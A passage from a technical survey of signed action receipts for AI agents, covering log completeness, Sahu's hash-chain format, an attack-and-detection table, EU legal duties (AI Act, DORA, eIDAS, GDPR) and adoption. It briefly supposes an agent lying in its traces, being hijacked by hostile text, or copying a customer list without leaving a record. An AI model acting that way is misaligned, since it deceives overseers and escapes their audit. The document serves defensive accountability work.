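Figuera distinguishes between verifying one receipt and having the complete set. Suppose the bank has published 20 receipts under the shop's token and the log returns only 10 of them, all of which pass every check. Sello's receipts have no sequence number and no previous hash, so nothing in those 10 shows that the others are missing.

Whoever runs the log, or a search service in front of it, may leave out results deliberately or by accident. A receipt may also be in the log's tree but missing from the search index, which is a problem with Rekor. Or the shop may have searched one log when the bank used another. In all these cases, the tree of hashes protects the entries but doesn't ensure that a search will return them.

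Figuera suggests three remedies:

- The log signs its answer to each search and states that the answer contains every match up to a given tree size.
- The shop downloads the whole log, or the relevant part, and does its own search.
- The bank submits each receipt to several independent logs, and the shop searches all of them.

A signature on a log's answer doesn't prove that the answer is correct. But if a monitor later finds a match that was left out, the signed answer proves that the log's operator gave a false one. With several logs, the shop gets the receipt as long as at least one has an honest operator and a working index. Downloading the whole log takes a lot of bandwidth and storage, but it is the only one of the three remedies that doesn't depend on someone else's search. It seems the best choice for an audit of large payments, provided that the shop also recomputes the root to confirm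 that its copy is complete.

The current version of Sello has none of these remedies. Its documentation describes the Rekor search software as a tool for finding receipts, not for proving that it has found them all.

### Actions that never produced a receipt

Even a complete copy of the log contains only the receipts that someone submitted. The agent may have used a service that doesn't issue receipts, or the operator's software may have skipped the recording step. The shop then sees an empty log and, as Figuera admits, can't tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere.

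Figuera sketches a partial solution based on "heartbeats". The agent's authorisation token would name certain services that must issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent has called them. If the receipts stopped, the shop would have evidence that someone was suppressing them. Figuera acknowledges that the operator could block the heartbeats and suggests sending some straight to the owner. An ordinary outage would also cause a gap, and the heartbeats would reveal nothing about services the token doesn't name.

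He also suggests comparing the receipts with the agent's own traces. If a trace contains a call that no receipt confirms, he concludes that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding, but the service may not issue receipts, its server may have crashed before sending one, or the log's search may have missed it. A receipt without a matching trace is more serious, because it means that a service recorded something the agent's record leaves out.

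For payments, the shop can also check its receipts against its bank statement. If the statement lists 12 refunds in June and the receipts cover only 11, either one refund never had a receipt or somebody has hidden it. This check works because the bank records refunds whether or not anyone makes receipts. Many other actions leave no independent record of how many took place. For example, an agent may copy a customer list elsewhere without leaving anything the shop can compare with its receipts.

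### True signatures on false statements

A false statement can also have a genuine signature. If the operator had never sent the 4,200-euro order and had made up the bank's reply, the auditor's findings would be the same as those in the table for the real refund.

Some statements are true but narrower than they sound. In Toraman's format, the verdict "EXECUTED" means the operator's side sent the action or tried to, so a bank, for example, may still have rejected the order. A receipt can also name the person who approved the action, but the checker doesn't compare that name with any key, so a receipt that names someone who never held a key still verifies.

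Toraman therefore separates three claims, any of which can be false when the others are true. For the refund, the claims are that a named manager approved this exact payment beforehand, that the bank reported paying it, and that the money arrived. A receipt in Toraman's format proves none of these. To prove them, the auditor would need the manager's own signature, the bank's signed reply, and a record from the customer's bank, respectively.

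A genuine signature can also mislead a reader about who made a record. When a receipt travels inside a signed envelope, anyone whose key the checker trusts can move it to a new envelope and sign that. They can't change the receipt without invalidating the inner signature, but if the checker reports the outer signer as the author, the reader will credit the wrong party.

### Sahu's case for working without a log

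Sahu (2026) argues in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that the basic check should not involve a log, notary or timestamp authority. Some organisations run agents on networks with no outside connection, so their software can't reach such a service. In a hostile dispute, an auditor may also have no reason to trust the people who run the log. With Sahu's format, the auditor needs only the file of receipts and the signer's public key, which she must get separately.

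Each line of the file is one signed receipt that records the action, its details, the time and whether the action succeeded. Each receipt after the first also contains a hash of the previous line exactly as written. Most similar designs convert the previous receipt to canonical form before hashing it, so a small difference in how two programs do the conversion can look like tampering. Sahu avoids this problem for the links, but the signatures still depend on canonical form. In a published test, changing the user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts invalidates the signature on line 1 and breaks the link on line 2.

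The format also allows extra fields that the signature doesn't cover. The hash in the next line protects these fields, but the last receipt has no next line, so anyone who can edit the file can change its extra fields undetected. Operators should keep anything important, such as a payment reference, in the signed fields.

The main objection is that the operator usually holds the signing key. Sahu concedes that anyone with the key can edit the history and re-sign it from any point onwards, but still says the format supports the claim that a log "has not been altered since it was written". The format can only reveal changes made by people without the key, and even they can remove entries from the end undetected.

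Sahu requires an outside anchor wherever a deployment needs to detect a missing end, and recommends a head statement as the minimum. The format leaves this statement out for now because some users may have nowhere to send it. Emirdag's design, by contrast, includes an independent custodian from the start.

The lack of a network is a weaker obstacle than Sahu suggests. A head statement is only a few lines of text, however long the chain, so staff at an isolated site could print it each evening and give it to a visiting inspector or mail it to the customer. The auditor could then compare the file with the printed statements, still working entirely offline. Sahu's format is reasonable when the main worry is that strangers will edit the records, but when the operator's own conduct is in dispute, someone independent of the operator needs to hold at least these statements.

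### Attacks and the mechanisms against them

| Attack | Mechanism that detects it | Mechanism that only narrows it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits a signed receipt | Operator's signature | None needed | Forgery with a stolen key |
| The operator rewrites old receipts and signs them again | Hashes that outsiders already hold | Hash chain, which forces the operator to re-sign every later receipt | Changes made before any hash left the operator |
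| Someone without the key deletes receipts from the middle | Previous hashes and sequence numbers | None needed | The operator can re-sign the rest |
| Someone cuts off the end of a chain | Up-to-date head statement held outside | Older head statement | Receipts written since the last statement |
| The operator backdates a provisional receipt | Requirement for a timestamp from before the action, or for the bank's signed reply with the receipt's hash | Timestamp from after the action | Clock errors, or a dishonest bank |
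| A thief signs with a stolen key | None that is reliable | Revocation by log time | Forgeries logged before the revocation |
| A log shows different histories to different readers | Signatures from enough witnesses | Occasional comparison of checkpoints | Corrupt witnesses |
| A log withholds search results | Full copy that matches the signed root | Signed answers, or several logs | Receipts that nobody submitted |
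| The operator completes only favourable receipts | Deadline for each outcome and a full count of provisional receipts | Running count inside the receipts | Provisional receipts that no outsider knows about |
| An action leaves no receipt | Independent record, such as a bank statement | Heartbeats, or comparison with the agent's traces | Actions that no outside record covers |
| The operator signs a false result | Signed receipt from the called service | Timestamp, which fixes when the operator made the claim | Services that sign nothing |
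| The operator and the called service agree on a lie | None that is reliable | Records from other parties | Lies that nobody else can contradict |

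## Legal duties, standards and adoption

EU law requires some organisations to keep logs of what their AI systems do, but it doesn't require the signatures, notaries or public logs described so far. Operators use these by choice or because a customer insists on them.

### Logs under the AI Act

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness or deciding who gets public benefits. They also include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts without supervision. A bank's agent that decides who gets a loan would be high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't, so the Act probably doesn't require a log of its refunds.

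The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. When a customer rents an agent from a software company, the company is usually the provider and the customer the deployer.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
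| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs that are under its control |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control |

Articles 19 and 26 require the logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

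Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

None of these articles mentions a signature, a hash, a timestamp or an outside party. A provider could satisfy Article 12 with an ordinary database that it can edit at will. A customer that rents an agent may have no logs under its control, and so none to keep. An authority can demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but those logs contain only the provider's account of events.

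These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Incidents under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, payment firms, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities, so it binds the bank in the refund example but not the shop. Article 17 requires financial entities to have a process for managing incidents in their computer systems and to record all such incidents and significant cyber threats.

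DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of the entity's systems and harms its data or services, so an ordinary refund isn't one. If hostile text hijacked an agent that the bank itself ran, the bank would probably have an incident to record under Article 17. It probably wouldn't if the shop's agent sent a well-formed order for the wrong amount, because the bank's systems would have worked as intended.

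DORA doesn't require signed or notarised records either, but a bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major. Staff can meet that deadline more easily if they can quickly establish what an agent did, and in what order.

### Mapping receipts to the law

*Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) is an individual Internet-Draft that matches receipt fields to legal duties. It builds on Farley's format, makes several of its optional fields compulsory and requires at least one outside timestamp, in RFC 3161 format or from OpenTimestamps. It also covers several US rules. The main EU mappings are as follows.

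| Duty | What Gomes Marques asks for |
|---|---|
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12(1)) | A receipt for every action on an outside resource, and another if somebody turns receipts off |
| Identify risks (12(2)(a)) | Fields that let an auditor find risky actions by searching, including the decision, the reason and the policy hash |
| Support monitoring after the sale (12(2)(b)) | A hash chain, with its latest hash available to the provider and the authorities on request |
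| Assign human oversight (26(2)) | Review by a named person where the deployer's own rules call for it, or a receipt recording that nobody did the review |
| Keep the logs (26(6)) | Storage for six calendar months, or longer if another law sets a longer minimum |
| Record incidents (DORA, 17(2)) | The part of the chain that covers the incident, with its timestamps |
| Classify incidents (DORA, 17(3)(b)) | A field for the class of incident |

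The storage rule looks like the easiest of these to get right. Gomes Marques counts the six months by the calendar and states that a deployer who follows this method satisfies Article 26(6). He warns that a company counting in days needs 184, because August through January has that many.

Keeping receipts for six months does not necessarily satisfy Article 26(6). Six months is the minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. If applicants refused by a bank's lending agent often complain eight or nine months later, six months is arguably too short, even if no other law sets a longer minimum. The article also covers all the logs that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls. A receipt in Farley's format records an access decision, so a deployer that keeps only receipts may delete other logs it had to keep.

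The mapping for Article 12(2)(b) is even weaker. Post-market monitoring under Article 72 means collecting and analysing data on how well the system performs. A hash chain helps to show that nobody altered the records, but it could remain intact while a lending agent misjudged one group of applicants for years.

Gomes Marques recommends a timestamp at least once an hour for DORA, compared with once a day elsewhere, because of the four-hour reporting deadline. He acknowledges that Article 17 sets no storage period and suggests 1,827 days, which covers any five calendar years, unless a more specific rule applies. One such rule, in the EU's money-laundering law, requires many customer records to be kept for five years after the customer relationship ends. A bank that counted the five years from the date of each payment could delete those records years too early.

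An operator that stores receipts for five years also has to keep the timestamps and the public keys, including keys it has stopped using, or nobody can check the old signatures. It needs the old policy files as well.

Gomes Marques writes that other logging methods remain valid and that his draft creates no legal presumption. The draft is useful as a checklist, but a receipt that meets all its requirements doesn't prove that the receipt's owner has obeyed the law.

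### Qualified timestamps and ledgers

The EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, eIDAS, covers electronic timestamps in Article 41. Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data it covers is unchanged, unless the other side proves otherwise. A court can't reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or unqualified, but whoever relies on an unqualified one may have to show that it is reliable.

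Only a qualified trust service provider can issue a qualified timestamp. A national authority supervises these providers, and each EU country publishes a list of the providers and services it has approved. A provider can offer both qualified and non-qualified timestamps, so the operator should check that the particular service is on the list.

A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers. The law presumes that records in such a ledger are unaltered and in a unique and accurate chronological order. One or more qualified providers must create and manage the ledger, establish where the records came from, and make any later change immediately detectable.

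A Rekor entry has neither status, because Sigstore isn't a qualified provider. Rekor may well count as an ordinary electronic ledger, so a European court could admit an entry as evidence and decide how much weight to give it. The mathematics is the same with or without qualified status, but the status affects which party has to explain it in court, and hiring an expert witness on Merkle trees may cost more than the 4,200-euro refund in dispute.

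An operator that expects disputes in the EU therefore has good reason to get a qualified timestamp on each important provisional receipt before the action, and to use Rekor as well if it wants public evidence. Gomes Marques doesn't require either. A receipt can satisfy his anchoring rule with OpenTimestamps alone, which carries no legal presumption.

Even a qualified timestamp can't show that the bank paid. If the operator put both the provisional and the outcome receipt in a qualified ledger, a court would presume that their order in the ledger was right, but not that the provisional receipt reached the ledger before the refund was made.

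### Erasing a permanent record

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when an organisation no longer needs it. The organisation can refuse while another law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim. These exceptions cover many receipts for a time, but an entry in Rekor is permanent and may outlast the reason for keeping it.

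Operators often hope to avoid the problem by publishing only hashes. Under the GDPR, whether this works depends on whether somebody could still connect the hash to a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. A hash in a public log could therefore be personal data for the shop, which has the customer's file, but not for a stranger.

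Gomes Marques stores personal data separately from the receipt. When a customer has a right to erasure, the operator deletes the stored data and keeps the receipt, with its hash, as evidence that some action took place. If the hash has no salt, deletion may achieve little, because the shop could still guess the order from its other files and check the guess against the hash.

His alternative is a keyed hash, which nobody can recompute without a secret. Once the operator destroys every copy of the secret, nobody can use the hash to check guesses about the original data. He requires keyed hashes for computer addresses, locations and similar details, but lets operators use a plain hash for the data behind an action. For a refund to a named customer, a keyed hash is clearly safer.

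If an operator used one secret for all customers, destroying it for one person would make everyone's receipts impossible to open. Farley allows an operator to derive its salts from a master secret for each person, provided that erasing one person's secret can't affect anyone else's commitments. His default of a fresh random salt for each field also solves the problem but leaves more salts to store and find.

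Sello is harder to reconcile with erasure. Its public log holds the encrypted receipt itself, and Figuera notes that an owner who loses the private key can never read any past receipt again. The shop could destroy its key to make one customer's receipts unreadable, but it would lose every other customer's receipts too. Figuera also suggests encrypting receipts to a regulator as a second reader, so that an audit wouldn't need the owner's cooperation. The regulator could then still read the receipts after the shop destroyed its key.

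Hashes also don't protect the other personal details in a public entry, such as an approver's email address in a signing certificate. Even with a well-made keyed hash, once the operator destroys the secret, neither the customer nor the shop can use the receipt to prove what happened to the refund. An operator should therefore check for an open dispute before erasing anything.

The least risky arrangement is probably to publish a single hash over a large batch of receipts, each with its own secret. The operator can then delete a receipt and its secret from its files. The public hash remains, but it is of little use for learning about any one customer.

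### Drafts that are still changing

None of the agent receipt formats discussed here is an IETF standard. The IETF's status page for the June 2026 version of Farley's draft listed it as an individual document with no publication stream and no responsible area director. Farley issued the next version on 29 August, and it expires on 2 March 2027. Gomes Marques's draft was also an individual document in May. The June version of Sirkkavaara's *Vaara Receipt* expires on 25 December 2026.

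Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no draft from the SCITT working group dealt with agents' tool calls. Individuals have since offered the group several profiles for agents, including Toraman's, but there is no public sign that the group has adopted any of them. The SCITT architecture is a standard, so an operator can rely on it, but the format of the receipt inside it remains unsettled.

The formats are changing quickly. Gomes Marques published the first version of his draft on 4 May 2026, the sixth on 31 May and the ninth on 31 August. His draft depends on Farley's, so it can't become an RFC until Farley's does.

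The two drafts also conflict. Gomes Marques describes his receipts as valid in Farley's format, but he adds a third top-level field where Farley allows exactly two, and he encodes signatures differently. He also leaves the signature out of the hash that links one receipt to the next, whereas Farley includes it. Gomes Marques discloses these differences, but a checker written strictly for Farley's August version could reject his receipts.

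Early users may also have trouble with old records. Farley's software, protect-mcp, used to shorten policy hashes to 16 characters and compute them differently depending on the policy engine. It stopped doing this in version 0.10.0, but Farley's June draft lists the earlier version 0.5.0. He now advises checkers to treat the old values as labels, which means an auditor can't use them to confirm which policy applied. A bank that must keep records for five years should be wary of a format that has changed this much in one summer.

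### Who uses receipts today

Farley reports 11 implementations and more than 10,000 downloads a month. Eight of the 11 come from ScopeBlind or Veritas Acta, the names under which he publishes the draft. The other three are projects at Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Sigstore, and by his own description none of them signs receipts:

- Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit reads and validates receipts that other software has made.
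- Amazon's Cedar project supplies the policy evaluation that a receipt can refer to.
- Sigstore's Rekor can store a receipt, as his proof of concept shows.

Farley cites three proposed code changes for Microsoft: a bridge to the policy engine and two sets of examples. He marks one of Amazon's changes as merged but gives no such status for Microsoft's. This is his account of another company's project, and even if Microsoft has accepted all three, examples in a code repository don't show that any of its customers use receipts. The download figure also comes from Farley, and automated systems often download the same package many times.

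The evidence of independent testing is stronger. Msebenzi built his own checker for Farley's format and found several errors, including contradictory rules about what the signature covers, which Farley then corrected. In another test, two separately developed policy engines produced eight receipts about the same action, and all eight could be matched through a shared hash. These tests show that outsiders can implement parts of the format, but not that any auditor, insurer or court has relied on a receipt.

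Receipts signed by the called service are less widely adopted. Figuera put adoption of Sello at zero in his paper of 30 May 2026, and there is no public sign that any bank or other service had begun issuing Sello receipts by early October.

### Why a bank would sign

Figuera writes that in 2026 services "wouldn't" issue these receipts. Running costs would be low, since creating a receipt takes under half a millisecond of computing time, but a bank would have to protect a new signing key, train staff and get its lawyers to approve the wording. Most of the benefit would go to shops. If the bank had made a mistake, the receipt would also be evidence against it. Until many services issue receipts, few shops will ask for them, so a bank that refuses loses no customers.

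#### Regulation

Figuera's first hope for adoption is regulation. He argues that Sello suits the logging duties in Articles 12 and 26 of the AI Act, and that services would adopt it or something like it if the European Commission specified a receipt format.

Those duties fall on the provider and the deployer of the AI system. A bank that receives an order from somebody else's agent is neither, so it could ignore even a compulsory format for Article 12 logs. Article 17 of DORA requires the bank to record its own incidents, but not to give customers signed copies. A law that made banks sign receipts would have to impose that duty directly on the service the agent calls, and neither Act does so now. The Omnibus has also weakened the near-term pressure on everyone else.

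#### Payment and contracts

Figuera's second idea is to link receipts to payment. Several companies are building systems through which agents pay for services, and these could release the money only when the seller provides a receipt. This would work well for a company that sells data to agents, because it would have to sign to get paid. It would help less with the refund, where the bank is moving the shop's money and can take its fee whether or not it signs. A seller could also get paid by signing "success" without delivering, so the buyer would still need to check the goods.

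Contracts can do something similar without a new payment system. A large retailer could require its bank to sign a reply to every agent order, and to agree that the retailer's record prevails if the bank can't produce that reply. A small shop lacks the bargaining power to demand this, but banks have plenty when they are the customer. DORA already requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents, and a bank renting an agent could add a requirement for receipts to that clause.

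#### Insurance and disputes

An insurer that covers losses from agents' mistakes is also a relying party, because it has to decide whose account of events to believe. It could charge policyholders less if they use services that sign receipts. But the discount would go to the shop or the software company, so it would influence the bank only if enough policyholders moved their business to banks that sign.

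Disputes give the bank a more direct reason. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Business customers can agree to waive this rule. Where it applies, a receipt the customer has held since the day of the payment is more convincing than a log the bank extracts months later. The receipt might also stop some complaints early, because the shop could see that its own agent ordered the $400 payment.

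Because a receipt also preserves the bank's errors, banks that make few errors have the most to gain. This supports Figuera's third idea, that services that sign receipts could earn more trust and charge higher prices. He concedes this would be slow, since customers must first understand receipts well enough to pay for them.

A bank could also start by checking receipts before it signs any. Gomes Marques describes an "Acceptor", a receiving party that carries out an agent's order only if the accompanying receipt passes verification. The bank would benefit immediately, because it could reject orders that lack a valid receipt from the operator without disclosing anything about itself. The shop would still have no signature from the bank, but the bank would already have software that reads receipts and matches them to orders, so adding its own signature to the reply would take much less work.
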